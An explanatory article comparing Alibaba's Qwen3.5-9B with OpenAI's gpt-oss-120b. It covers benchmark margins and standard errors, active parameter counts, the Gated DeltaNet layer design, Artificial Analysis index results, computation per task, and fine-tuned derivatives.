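
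Alibaba left the gpt-oss scores blank for four further tests of software tool use or planning. Those scores would have been useful because OpenAI describes tool use as a particular strength of gpt-oss.

### How large a lead has to be

Headlines most often quoted Qwen3.5-9B's score of 81.7 on GPQA Diamond, which is 1.6 points higher than gpt-oss-120b's. Several web guides, including Qwen-Image-2512's, wrongly gave gpt-oss-120b's score as 71.5, which would make the lead 10.2 points. That score belongs to gpt-oss-20b, which is in the next column of Alibaba's table.

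GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so 1.6 points is about three questions. To judge whether three questions mean anything, treat the 198 as a sample from all the questions of this kind that somebody could have written. Another sample would have given a somewhat different score. The usual size of that variation is the standard error:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share of right answers and n is the number of questions. The standard error is √(0.801 × 0.199 ÷ 198), or 2.8 points, for gpt-oss-120b and 2.7 points for the 9B model. If the two errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √(2.8² + 2.7²), or about 3.9 points, which is more than twice the lead.

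The errors are not fully independent, because both models answered the same 198 questions. A question that is unusually hard for one model is probably hard for the other, so the difference between their scores varies less than the formula implies. Even so, the two models are statistically tied on this benchmark. In the case most favorable to the 9B model, their results would have differed on only three questions, and the 9B model would have answered all three correctly. If the models were equally good, that would happen one time in eight, the same chance as a fair coin coming up heads three times in a row.

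Neither score corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 198, so both must be averages over repeated attempts. Averaging reduces the effect of luck in a model's answers, but every attempt uses the same 198 questions.

Other rows hold up better or worse depending on their length:

- MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so the standard error of the difference is about 0.5 points and the 9B model's lead of 1.7 is well outside it. A change of prompt could still move either score by that much.
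- LongBench v2 has 503 questions. The lead of 7.0 is a little over two standard errors, so it is probably real. gpt-oss-120b also has a context window of 131,072 tokens, half that of Qwen3.5-9B, and some of the texts are longer than that.
- AA-LCR has 100 questions, and the lead of 12.3 points is 1.8 standard errors. It points in the same direction as LongBench v2, which makes both more believable.
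- Each HMMT set usually has 30 problems, so OpenAI's lead of about 7 points comes to two problems in each round. That is within the error even when the two rounds are combined.
- LiveCodeBench's gap of 17.1 would be 2.8 standard errors even if the test had only 100 problems. The larger model is better at programming.

The 9B model's deficit in contest mathematics and its lead in graduate-level science are therefore less certain than they appear in the table. Its advantage on long texts and its weakness in programming are the most certain differences.

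### "Thirteen times larger"

OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-120b has 116.8 billion parameters, about 13 times as many as Qwen3.5-9B. But it is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 5.1 billion parameters for each token, fewer than Qwen3.5-9B uses.

Each of gpt-oss-120b's 36 layers has 128 experts, and the router picks four of them for each token, so about 3.6 billion of the experts' 114.7 billion parameters are active. The attention layers and the table that turns the final result into token probabilities add about 1.5 billion, for a total of about 5.1 billion. OpenAI doesn't count the table for input tokens, because the model only looks up one row of it at a time. Without its own input table, which has 248,320 × 4,096 entries (about 1 billion), Qwen3.5-9B has about 8 billion active parameters, or 1.6 times as many as gpt-oss-120b.

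The memory comparison depends on how many bits each parameter takes up. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to work with its experts stored at 4.25 bits per parameter, and the released file is 65 GB.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 9 billion | 116.8 billion |
| Active parameters, by OpenAI's rule | about 8 billion | 5.1 billion |
| Released weights | 18 GB | 65 GB |
| Read from memory per token, as released | 16 GB | 5 GB |
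| Read from memory per token, 9B model at 4 bits | about 4 to 6 GB | 5 GB |

The 5 GB figure for gpt-oss-120b is an estimate. The 3.6 billion active expert parameters take up 1.9 GB at 4.25 bits each, and the other 1.5 billion take up 3.1 GB at 16 bits each, the precision implied by the file size.

In the versions used for the published scores, gpt-oss-120b takes up 3.6 times as much memory as Qwen3.5-9B but reads about a third as much data from memory per token, so it should generate text faster on a machine that can hold both. Reducing the 9B model to 4 bits makes the two about equal in speed and makes the 9B model 11 to 14 times smaller in memory, close to the headline figure, but Alibaba's scores are not for a 4-bit version.

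The 9B model's result is still important. A laptop with 16 GB of memory can't run gpt-oss-120b at any useful speed, so its owner cares about the total parameter count. The comparison is misleading only when people take "13 times smaller" to mean 13 times less computation. Computation per answer also depends on how many tokens a model writes, which Alibaba's table doesn't include.

VentureBeat mistakenly described the small models as sparse mixture-of-experts models too. The likely source is the model card's list of highlights, which covers the whole Qwen3.5 family and mentions mixture-of-experts. The same card shows an ordinary feed-forward block in every layer, and Artificial Analysis also lists the four small models as dense. Alibaba has since gone back to mixture-of-experts for local use. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reports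 that the company released a model with 35 billion total parameters and 3 billion active ones on 4 December.

### Gated DeltaNet layers

Qwen3.5-9B has 32 layers in eight groups of four. Three layers in each group use a method called Gated DeltaNet to relate a token to earlier ones, and the fourth uses attention. A Gated DeltaNet layer has a state of fixed size, like the Mamba layers in Nemotron Nano 9B v2, but it overwrites old information differently.

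The state is a grid of numbers that works as a lookup table. For each token, the layer computes a key, which stands for what the information is about, and a value, which is the information. It also computes a query, which it uses to read from the table. In symbols, with k, v and q for the key, value and query:

new state = old state × (α × I − β × k kᵀ) + β × v kᵀ

output = new state × q

I is the matrix that leaves the state unchanged, and k kᵀ picks out the part of the state stored under the key k. The layer computes α and β from the token, and both are between 0 and 1. The formula does two simple things. For the entry under the current key,

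new entry = (α − β) × old entry + β × new value

and entries under unrelated keys are just multiplied by α.

Suppose a text gives a meeting time of 3 o'clock and later moves it to 5. With α = 1 and β = 0.9, Gated DeltaNet changes the entry for the meeting time to 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.8. It leaves every other entry unchanged because its subtraction, called the delta rule, removes only what the new value replaces. The simplest kind of fixed-state layer only adds, so its entry would become 3 + 5 = 8, a mixture of old and new. A Mamba-style layer can fade its old state before adding. Setting α to 0.1 would bring its entry close to 5, but would also erase nine tenths of everything else in the state. Real entries are lists of numbers without such plain meanings, but the arithmetic is the same.

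The state still has limited room. In Qwen3.5-9B each key has 128 numbers, so one table can hold at most 128 keys without any interference between them. *Gated Delta Networks* (2024), the paper that introduced the method, says that a fixed-size state makes it hard to retrieve particular details, and adds attention layers that cover a window of recent tokens. Alibaba's attention layers cover the whole text. They also have a gate on their output, which makes training more stable, according to *Qwen3.5* (2026), an article on the 397B model, which has the same three-to-one mix.

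Because only eight layers use attention, the model needs much less memory for its context. Each of these layers stores 2,048 numbers per token, so at 16 bits all eight store 33 kilobytes per token, compared with 147 for a typical 8B model. The states of the other 24 layers add about 25 megabytes, however long the text is. A context of 8,000 tokens therefore takes about 0.3 GB instead of 1.2 GB. By the estimates used earlier, the model at 4 bits needs 6.3 GB in all, which leaves more room under the 8 GB rule for phones.

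Alibaba also trained the model with an extra part that guesses several tokens ahead. This part does the job of the separate draft model in speculative decoding.

None of this explains the high scores. Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, an earlier Alibaba model, has the same mix of layers. In Alibaba's table, it scored 51.7 on AA-LCR and 73.7 on the February HMMT problems, while Qwen3.5-9B scored 63.0 and 83.2. The comparison is imperfect because the earlier model uses only 3 billion parameters per token, but it suggests that the training changed more than the design did.

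### What Alibaba disclosed about the training

Alibaba names two main changes in training. The first is that Qwen3.5 learned from images and text together from the start, whereas the previous generation had separate lines of text models and image models. The new models trained on much more combined text and image data, with stricter filtering and more material in science, reasoning and languages other than Chinese and English. Alibaba also enlarged the vocabulary from about 150,000 tokens to 250,000, so common words in more languages now take one token instead of several. Alibaba Cloud reports that this makes reading and writing 10 to 60 percent more efficient in most languages.

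The second change is reinforcement learning in a very large number of simulated environments. An environment is a program that gives the model a task, such as operating a computer or helping a customer, and then checks the result. Alibaba credits this training with most of the improvement over Qwen3 that came after pretraining, and writes that it made the environments harder and more varied instead of "optimizing for specific metrics". Its evidence is a chart showing that the large model's average rank on five tests of tool use and planning rises with the amount of this training.

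The small model's scores on tests of this kind fit the explanation. On TAU2-Bench, the test with a simulated customer, Qwen3.5-9B scored 79.1 and Qwen3-Next scored 57.4. On DeepPlanning they scored 18.0 and 0.4. The 4B model scored 79.9 on TAU2-Bench, slightly more than the 9B, so at least there training seems to matter much more than the number of parameters. Alibaba has not published a comparison of the same small model with and without the new environments. The February announcement is about the 397B model. Its closest reference to the small ones is a statement that the reinforcement learning software supports Qwen3.5 models of all sizes.

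It is also unclear whether Alibaba distilled the small models from a larger one. Neither the model card nor the February announcement mentions distillation. Alibaba did distill Qwen3-8B, but it may have trained the next generation differently.

The announcement promised a more detailed technical report. *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2026) appeared in April 2026, but it covers a different member of the family. In November, the textbook-style paper *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) still cited the February announcement as the official source for Qwen3.5-9B. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much distillation, reinforcement learning and better data each contributed to the scores, though they partly can for Qwen3-8B.

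Alibaba hasn't published the model's training data, so outsiders can't check it for benchmark questions. Most of the benchmarks in the table are older than the model, so memorized questions could have raised some of its scores.

### The recommended test conditions

Alibaba's scores are for a model that is allowed to write long outputs. Qwen recommends a limit of 32,768 output tokens for most questions and 81,920 for hard mathematics and programming problems. It also advises keeping a context window of at least 128,000 tokens "to preserve thinking capabilities". Reasoning mode is on by default.

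The sampling settings also matter. For general questions, Alibaba recommends a temperature of 1.0 and a presence penalty of 1.5. The penalty makes tokens that have already appeared less likely, which helps prevent endless repetition, but too high a value can make the model mix languages and score slightly lower. For precise coding, Alibaba suggests a temperature of 0.6 and no penalty. Running the model with a program's default settings may give different results, which would be a reason to distrust both low and high scores.

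Even with the smaller cache, a context of 128,000 tokens takes up about 4.3 GB. The 4-bit weights take up another 6 GB, bringing the total to more than 10 GB, which is too much for a phone with 12 GB of memory. An answer that used the full 81,920 tokens would also take 72 minutes at the estimated 19 tokens per second on a current iPhone.

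## Independent retests of Qwen3.5-9B and other 9-billion-parameter models

Alibaba chose the benchmarks on the Qwen3.5-9B model card and ran its own model on them. Three days after the release, Artificial Analysis published results for the model on ten tests it had selected itself, and it also ran gpt-oss-120b on those tests. Qwen3.5-9B scored 32.4 overall and gpt-oss-120b scored 33.3, so the two match on average, but they differ by up to 21 points on single tests. Qwen3.5-9B probably did several times as much computation to get its score.

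### What an outside evaluator changes

Testing a model involves many small decisions, such as how to word the prompt, how long the answer may be, how many attempts to average and what counts as a right answer. Each can move a score by a few points. Alibaba and OpenAI got results 3.1 points apart for the same model on MMMLU. When one evaluator tests two models, most of these decisions affect both in the same way.

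Artificial Analysis gives every model the same instructions, without solved examples. On multiple-choice tests, a program looks for a last line such as "Answer: B" and tries several other patterns if it finds none, so a model doesn't lose points for unusual formatting. On tests with open answers, a language model judges whether the answer means the same as the official one. Artificial Analysis runs most of the tests several times and averages the results.

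Test conditions still vary between models because Artificial Analysis uses the temperature each developer recommends and lets each reasoning model write as many tokens as its developer allows. Alibaba recommends up to 81,920 tokens for hard problems, so Qwen3.5-9B could reason at great length in these tests too. No online service offered Qwen3.5-9B at the time, so Artificial Analysis presumably ran the released 16-bit weights, which are too big for a phone.

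Independent retests don't rule out contamination either. At least six of the ten tests are public, and a model that has memorized their questions will do well no matter who runs them.

### The Intelligence Index in March 2026

Artificial Analysis combines its test results into one number, the Intelligence Index. Version 4.0, used from January to June 2026, replaced MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench and AIME 2025 with much harder tests because the best models had become too good at them. According to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*, top models scored 73 on the previous version and 50 or below on the new one.

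| Category | Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | GDPval-AA | Produce documents, spreadsheets and diagrams like those people make at work |
| Agents | τ²-Bench Telecom | Help a simulated phone customer, using software tools |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench Hard | Complete tasks on a computer by typing commands |
| Coding | SciCode | Write programs that solve scientific problems step by step |
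| General | AA-LCR | Answer questions about sets of long documents |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Answer factual questions, with a penalty for wrong answers |
| General | IFBench | Follow precise instructions |
| Scientific reasoning | Humanity's Last Exam | Answer very hard expert questions |
| Scientific reasoning | GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions |
| Scientific reasoning | CritPt | Solve research-style physics problems |

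Each category counts for a quarter of the index. In GDPval-AA, two models do the same task and a third model picks the better result, as *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* explains.

The index's tests differ a lot from Alibaba's. Only three of the ten (GPQA Diamond, IFBench and AA-LCR) appear on Alibaba's card with scores for both models. The index is almost entirely in English, so it has no equivalent of the nine rows in Alibaba's table that test Chinese or several languages at once, and the 9B model led on six of those. It also doesn't test image reading, which Qwen3.5-9B can do and gpt-oss-120b can't. But it also omits contest mathematics and contest programming, where the 9B model was behind.

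### The results of 5 March 2026

Qwen3.5-9B scored 32 on this version, and its smaller relatives with 4, 2 and 0.8 billion parameters scored 27, 16 and 9. Artificial Analysis wrote that the 9B model had about twice the score of the next models under 10 billion parameters, Falcon-H1R-7B with 16 and NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B v2 with 15. That comparison leaves out some of Alibaba's own models, including Qwen3 4B 2507, an updated model from the previous generation, which has a score of 18 in the same article. The 9B model's lead over the best older small model was therefore 14 points.

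The improvement over the previous generation grew with size:

| Size | Older model | Score | Qwen3.5 model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1B | Qwen3 0.6B | 6.5 | 0.8B | 9 |
| About 2B | Qwen3 1.7B | 13 (estimate) | 2B | 16 |
| 4B | Qwen3 4B 2507 | 18 | 4B | 27 |
| 8B to 9B | Qwen3 VL 8B | 17 | 9B | 32 |

One explanation is that the new training methods need a certain number of parameters to work well. But the older 8B model scored lower than the older 4B one, so the last gain in the table looks bigger than it would against a stronger predecessor.

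The results also support part of Alibaba's claim that its small models outperform OpenAI's. OpenAI's smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b, scored about 24 on this version, according to Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026). Alibaba's 9B model beat it by 8 points, and even the 4B model beat it by 3.

### Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-120b, test by test

The table below compares gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-4B on the seven tests with scores for all three, in percent. The scores are Artificial Analysis's results, as republished by other websites. Those for gpt-oss-120b are from Design for Online's *OpenAI*, and those for Qwen3.5-9B are from Dataconomy's *Qwen3.5 9B (Reasoning)* (2026). The scores for Qwen3.5-4B are from LLMBase's *gpt-oss-120b (high) vs. Qwen3.5 4B (Reasoning)*, which has the same figures for gpt-oss-120b as Design for Online.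 Dataconomy prints two scores as 806% and 133%, which are evidently missing their decimal points.

| Test | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | gpt-oss-120b | 9B minus 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench Telecom | 92.1 | 86.8 | 65.8 | +21.0 |
| AA-LCR | 55.7 | 59.0 | 50.7 | +8.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 77.1 | 80.6 | 78.2 | +2.4 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | 18.2 | 24.2 | 23.5 | +0.7 |
| IFBench | 52.0 | 66.7 | 69.0 | −2.3 |
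| Humanity's Last Exam | 7.8 | 13.3 | 18.5 | −5.2 |
| SciCode | 16.1 | 27.5 | 38.9 | −11.4 |
| Whole index (ten tests) | 27.1 | 32.4 | 33.3 | −0.9 |

The models match on the index but not on the individual tests, though three of the seven differences are too small to be meaningful. Terminal-Bench Hard has 44 tasks with three attempts each, and the 9B model succeeded in 32 of the 132 attempts, compared with 31 for gpt-oss-120b. The differences on GPQA Diamond and IFBench are smaller than one standard error. The lead on AA-LCR, which has 100 questions, is only about 1.2 standard errors, but Alibaba's two long-document tests favor the same model.

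The other three gaps are more substantial. τ²-Bench Telecom has 114 tasks, and the 9B model's lead of 21 points is almost four standard errors. This is surprising because OpenAI had described tool use as a strength of gpt-oss. The 4B model did even better, as it had in Alibaba's own tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, which has about 2,500 questions, the larger model's lead of 5.2 points is about five standard errors. The SciCode gap is consistent with Alibaba's own figures, in which the 9B model trailed by 17 and 12 points on two programming benchmarks.

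The weights explain how such different profiles produce nearly equal totals. The two sites also list a coding score for each model, and these scores fit a formula in which Terminal-Bench Hard counts twice as much as SciCode:

Qwen3.5-9B: (2 × 24.2 + 27.5) ÷ 3 = 25.3

gpt-oss-120b: (2 × 23.5 + 38.9) ÷ 3 = 28.6

Coding is a quarter of the index, so this 3.3-point gap adds 0.8 points to the larger model's lead, nearly all of the 0.9 that separates the two. Their differences in the other three categories almost cancel out. Since the 9B model did much better on τ²-Bench, gpt-oss-120b must have done better overall on the three tests missing from the table, likely because of factual knowledge. If SciCode counted as much as Terminal-Bench Hard, the larger model would lead by more. A plain average of the seven tests puts the 9B model ahead, by 51.2 to 49.2. Neither ranking is more correct, because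 the weights depend on what the user wants the model for.

The outside scores also allow a check on Alibaba's. Here are the three tests that both ran:

| Test | 9B, by Alibaba | 9B, by Artificial Analysis | gpt-oss-120b, by Alibaba | gpt-oss-120b, by Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 81.7 | 80.6 | 80.1 | 78.2 |
| IFBench | 64.5 | 66.7 | 69.0 | 69.0 |
| AA-LCR | 63.0 | 59.0 | 50.7 | 50.7 |

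Alibaba's scores for Qwen3.5-9B are within 4 points of the independent ones, and one is lower. It did not inflate these scores. Its IFBench, AA-LCR and MMLU-Pro (80.8) scores for gpt-oss-120b match the independent ones to the decimal. Alibaba probably copied these three from Artificial Analysis, which ran gpt-oss-120b at its highest reasoning level. That makes it less likely that Alibaba weakened its rival by choosing a lower level. If so, some rows on the model card compare Alibaba's run of Qwen3.5-9B with Artificial Analysis's run of gpt-oss-120b. When the same evaluator runs both models on AA-LCR, Qwen3.5-9B's lead falls from 12.3 points to 8.3.

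LiveCodeBench is an exception. Artificial Analysis measured 87.8 for gpt-oss-120b before it dropped the test, while Alibaba's model card lists 82.7. The two scores may come from different sets of problems. If they come from the same set, the 9B model trails gpt-oss-120b in contest programming by about 22 points instead of 17.

### Tokens and computation

Qwen3.5-9B generated about 260 million tokens to complete the index in March, and the related 2B model generated about 390 million. Most leading models at the time generated far fewer, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which used 57 million. Dataconomy's copy of the data from April lists 200 million for the 9B model and doesn't explain the difference.

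To produce a token, a model does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each active parameter, so multiplying its output tokens by its active parameters gives a rough measure of the computation it needs. Artificial Analysis uses a similar measure, which it calls a compute proxy. The table shows this measure for several models on the same version of the index, with the last column in billions of billions.

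| Model | Index | Output tokens | Active parameters | Tokens × parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 260 million | 9 billion | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 42 | 98 million | 27 billion | 2.6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 45 | 86 million | 17 billion | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 37 | 100 million | 3 billion | 0.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 39 | 39 million | 31 billion | 1.2 |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 31 | 73 million | 4 billion | 0.3 |

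The 9B model needed almost as much computation as the 27B model, which scored 10 points higher. It needed more than Alibaba's 397B model, which scored 13 points higher. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 5 points higher than the 9B model with about an eighth of the computation. The 9B model does use less memory. The 35B model's weights would take up 17.5 GB at 4 bits, too much for a phone.

Artificial Analysis (2025) counted 21 million tokens for gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, on an older version of the index. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Luna (max) vs. gpt-oss-120b (high)* reports 84 million on version 4.3, in September 2026. Version 4.0 falls between the two in time and difficulty, so the model's count on it was probably between 21 and 84 million. Even the higher count, multiplied by the model's 5.1 billion active parameters, gives only 0.43 billion billion. By OpenAI's counting rule the 9B model has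 about 8 billion active parameters, which gives 2.1 billion billion, or about five times as much. To use that much computation, gpt-oss-120b would have had to generate about 400 million tokens. If the correct count for the 9B model is 200 million tokens, the ratio falls to about four.

Estimates of computation per task are less certain. gpt-oss-120b wrote an average of 27,000 tokens per task on version 4.3 and uses 5.1 billion parameters for each token, which comes to about 140 trillion parameter uses. If the 9B model wrote three times as many tokens per task, as the totals of 260 million and 84 million tokens suggest, it needed about 670 trillion. These estimates count only the tokens the models write, not the prompts and documents they read. Reading is a large part of the work when a model uses tools, because it has to read the result of every step.

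The price of a task covers the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Terra vs Qwen3.5 9B* puts the cost of Qwen3.5-9B at $0.21 per task in the autumn of 2026, compared with $0.11 for gpt-oss-120b on the same tasks. Only about 1.6 cents of that $0.11 paid for the tokens gpt-oss-120b wrote. Prices also depend on how many companies offer a model and how well they use their chips, so they are a poor guide to how much computation it needs. Still, someone who rents a model over the internet has no reason to expect the smaller one to cost less.

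It's hard to tell how much of the 9B model's score comes from its long answers. With reasoning mode off, the 27B model used about a quarter as many tokens (25 million instead of 98 million) and scored 37 instead of 42. The 9B model may depend more on writing out its steps, so its score might drop further without reasoning mode.

### Ornith-1.5-9B and training on self-made tasks

Because Qwen3.5-9B has open weights, other developers can train it further. One result is Ornith-1.5-9B, released in August 2026. Its model card, ornith-ai's *Ornith-1.5-9B*, describes two generations of the model. Ornith-1.0 started from Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models and added more pretraining and reinforcement learning. This training jointly improved the model's attempts at tasks and the scaffold, the program that gives the model instructions and tools.

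Ornith-1.5's training system also invents the tasks, builds a scaffold for solving them, lets the model try, and uses reinforcement learning to make successful behavior more likely, then repeats the process. The developer no longer needs people to write the problems, which is expensive to do in large numbers. The risk is that the system will invent tasks that are easy to check or resemble well-known benchmarks.

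The model card lists 15 results, and Ornith-1.5-9B beats Qwen3.5-9B on all of them. The table gives seven, in percent.

| Test | Content | Qwen3.5-9B | Ornith-1.0-9B | Ornith-1.5-9B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Tasks by typed commands | 21.3 | 43.1 | 46.2 | 42.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software bugs | 53.2 | 69.4 | 70.6 | 52.0 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Harder software changes | 31.3 | 42.9 | 47.5 | 35.7 |
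| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 81.7 | 82.5 | 86.4 | 84.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions, no tools | 14.7 | 16.8 | 20.2 | 19.5 |
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts online | 41.5 | 44.8 | 56.4 | – |
| Toolathlon-Verified | Long tasks with many tools | 29.6 | 33.4 | 41.2 | 52.8 |

Ornith-1.5-9B beats Gemma 4 31B, a model more than three times its size, on 10 of the 12 tests that have scores for both. It also scores close to Alibaba's newer Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, but wins only 4 of their 15 comparisons. Most of the improvement in coding came with Ornith-1.0, before the system generated its own tasks. On Terminal-Bench, Ornith-1.0 gained almost 22 points and Ornith-1.5 only 3 more. The generated tasks may have helped more with web search, where Ornith-1.5 gained almost 12 points.

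The test conditions were generous. On Terminal-Bench, each run could last four hours on a machine with 32 processor cores, and the developer changed both the testing software and the template that formats the model's input. It explains that the template has to be the same in testing as in training, which is reasonable. To guard against cheating in the software tests, it deleted the projects' histories, which contain the correct fixes, and cut off network access. The baseline also looks fair, since its score of 14.7 for Qwen3.5-9B on Humanity's Last Exam is a little higher than the 13.3 that Artificial Analysis measured.

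Early user reactions were mixed and are much weaker evidence than a test. In the first days, ornith-ai's discussion page had threads titled "I was excited, until I ran it" and "This model ignore knowledge from outside". In two other threads, users reported that the model introduced itself as Claude, Anthropic's model. Training on text written by Claude could cause this, and so could training inside Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, which the developer used for some of its tests. Neither would show that the scores are wrong. The August 2026 iPhone test covered the previous version, Ornith-1.0-9B, but the large gains on the model card are for the full 16-bit model on tasks much longer than any in that test.

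### Scores on later versions of the index

Artificial Analysis revised its index eight times between June and November 2026. The same models got very different scores as a result:

| Model | Version 4.0 (January to June) | Version 4.1 (June to September) | Version 4.3 (September to October) | Version 5 (from October) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | – | 11 | – |
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 | – | 12 | 4 |
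| gpt-oss-20b | 24 | 15 | – | – |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 37 | 30 | – | – |
| Qwen3.8 27B | – | 52 | – | 20 |

The 4.1 scores for gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B are from Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 35B A3B vs gpt-oss-20b*. In August, Willison (2026) called Qwen3.8 27B's score of 52 astonishing in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Comparing that score with the model's later score of 20 would suggest that it had become much worse, but its weights were the same.

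No single factor can convert scores between versions of the index, because the drop is different for each model. Qwen3.8 27B's version 5 score is more than a third of its version 4.1 score, while gpt-oss-120b's is about an eighth of its version 4.0 score. The new versions use different tests, and each model does better on some than on others. Of the ten tests in the March index, only AA-Omniscience remains under its old name, and it has changed too. Version 5 has nine tests and gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general ability. Many of its tasks take hours, such as working through a business project with thousands of files.

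Scores on the same test can also change. Artificial Analysis has replaced the language models that grade answers, raised time limits and corrected faulty tasks. gpt-oss-120b scored 38.9 on SciCode in the spring and 34 in September. Only scores from the same version are therefore comparable, and it is safest to take both from the same page on the same day.

On version 4.3, Qwen3.5-9B was again one point behind gpt-oss-120b, but this time the small gap was much weaker evidence that the models had similar ability. gpt-oss-120b scored 0 on three of the ten tests, 1 percent on the physics test and 4 percent on questions about long professional documents. Models of different ability will tie on a test that is too hard for both.

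Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High)* gives the larger model only 4 points on version 5. By then the model was more than a year old, and much smaller models had passed it. On 2 December 2026, MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B, a mixture-of-experts model from OpenBMB with 15 billion total and 2.8 billion active parameters, scored 11. No other open model with so few active parameters had scored as high, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). K2 Horizon MoVA 36B A4B, with more than twice as many total parameters, scored 14, and Meta's dense Muse Glimmer 30B scored 6. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open model with 552 billion total parameters, scored 33.

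The best open models of about 30 billion parameters scored 20 on the Intelligence Index, but two of them again got very different results on individual tests. Artificial Analysis' *Nanbeige has released Nanbeige4.3-33B scoring 20 on the Intelligence Index* (2026) compares Nanbeige4.3-33B, made by the Chinese recruitment company BOSS Zhipin, with Qwen3.8 27B. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Nanbeige4.3-33B scored 30 percent and Qwen3.8 27B scored 6 percent. On a set of difficult expert questions, Nanbeige scored 7 percent and Qwen scored 15 percent. Nanbeige also wrote 44 percent more tokens per task.

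MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B comes closest to fitting on a phone. Its weights would take up 7.5 GB at 4 bits, and the software and context would push it slightly over the 8 GB rule. Because it has few active parameters, it could generate up to about 83 tokens per second on the iPhone 18 Pro. But it writes an average of 84,000 tokens for each task on the index, which would take at least 17 minutes.

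## Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-5 (April 2026), equal on average but not in factual knowledge

On 13 April 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that open models with fewer than 32 billion parameters now offered "GPT-5 level intelligence". Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, a dense model three times the size of Qwen3.5-9B, scored 42 on the Intelligence Index. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had the same score at its medium reasoning setting. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 39, the same as GPT-5 at the low setting. At 4 bits per weight, Qwen3.5-27B runs on a laptop but is too big for a phone.

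The table shows the scores that Artificial Analysis gave for each pair.

| | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-5 (medium) | Gemma 4 31B | GPT-5 (low) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 42 | 42 | 39 | 39 |
| Agentic Index (tasks with software tools) | 55 | 46 | – | – |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | – | – | 36 | 27 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | – | – | 23 | 18 |
| AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge) | −42 | −10 | −45 | −10 |

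The open models lead on tasks that use tools and on very hard expert questions, but trail by more than 30 points on factual knowledge. Artificial Analysis reported the knowledge gap in the same article and linked it to model size. GPT-5's scores support that link, since more reasoning raised its index from 39 to 42 but left its knowledge score at −10.

### How AA-Omniscience works

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) measures the facts a model has stored, using 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. A program built on GPT-5 drew the questions from authoritative sources, rewrote ambiguous ones and dropped those that were too easy for the leading models. In one question, the model must give the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8. An answer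 of 25 counts as partly correct, and 28.0 counts as wrong.

The models have no tools or web access, and the prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Another language model sorts the answers into correct, partly correct, wrong and declined. Two formulas then summarize the results:

score = 100 × (correct − wrong) ÷ all questions

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly correct + declined)

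Artificial Analysis reported that Qwen3.5-9B answered 14.7 percent of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 82 percent. The rate applies to the 85.3 percent it didn't get right:

wrong answers = 0.82 × 85.3 = 69.9 percent

score = 14.7 − 69.9 = −55.2

The published score is −56, and rounding in the 82 percent explains the difference. On the remaining 15 percent of questions, the model declined or was partly correct. It answered about 70 percent of the questions wrong, even though the prompt invited it to decline.

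A high hallucination rate doesn't by itself mean a low score. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had a rate of 81 percent, almost the same as the 9B model's. But it answered 39 percent of the questions correctly, which left fewer to get wrong, and its score works out to about −10. When the two models didn't give the right answer, they declined about equally often, so the 45-point gap between their scores came from a difference in factual knowledge.

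Such a large gap can disappear in the average because the knowledge test has a small weight. According to VentureBeat, accuracy and hallucination rate each made up 6.25 percent of version 4 of the index. If that version counted 100 minus the hallucination rate, as the current one does, GPT-5 (high) earned 0.0625 × (39 + 19), or 3.6 index points, from the test, and Qwen3.5-9B earned 0.0625 × (14.7 + 18), or 2.0. The 45-point gap in knowledge therefore changed the index by 1.6 points. Agent tasks made up a quarter of the index, so Qwen3.5-27B's 9-point lead on them was worth about 2.3 points.

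### How many facts fit into a parameter

A model can use one method, such as long division, to solve many problems without storing more for each one, and better training can teach the method with fewer parameters. Most facts, however, each take additional storage. Bojie Li of Pine AI gives the example of university founding years in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026). A model might guess that a university was founded between 1500 and 2025, which leaves about 500 possible years. Storing the right year takes log₂ 500, or about 9 bits, and the next university takes another 9 because neither year can be worked out from the other.

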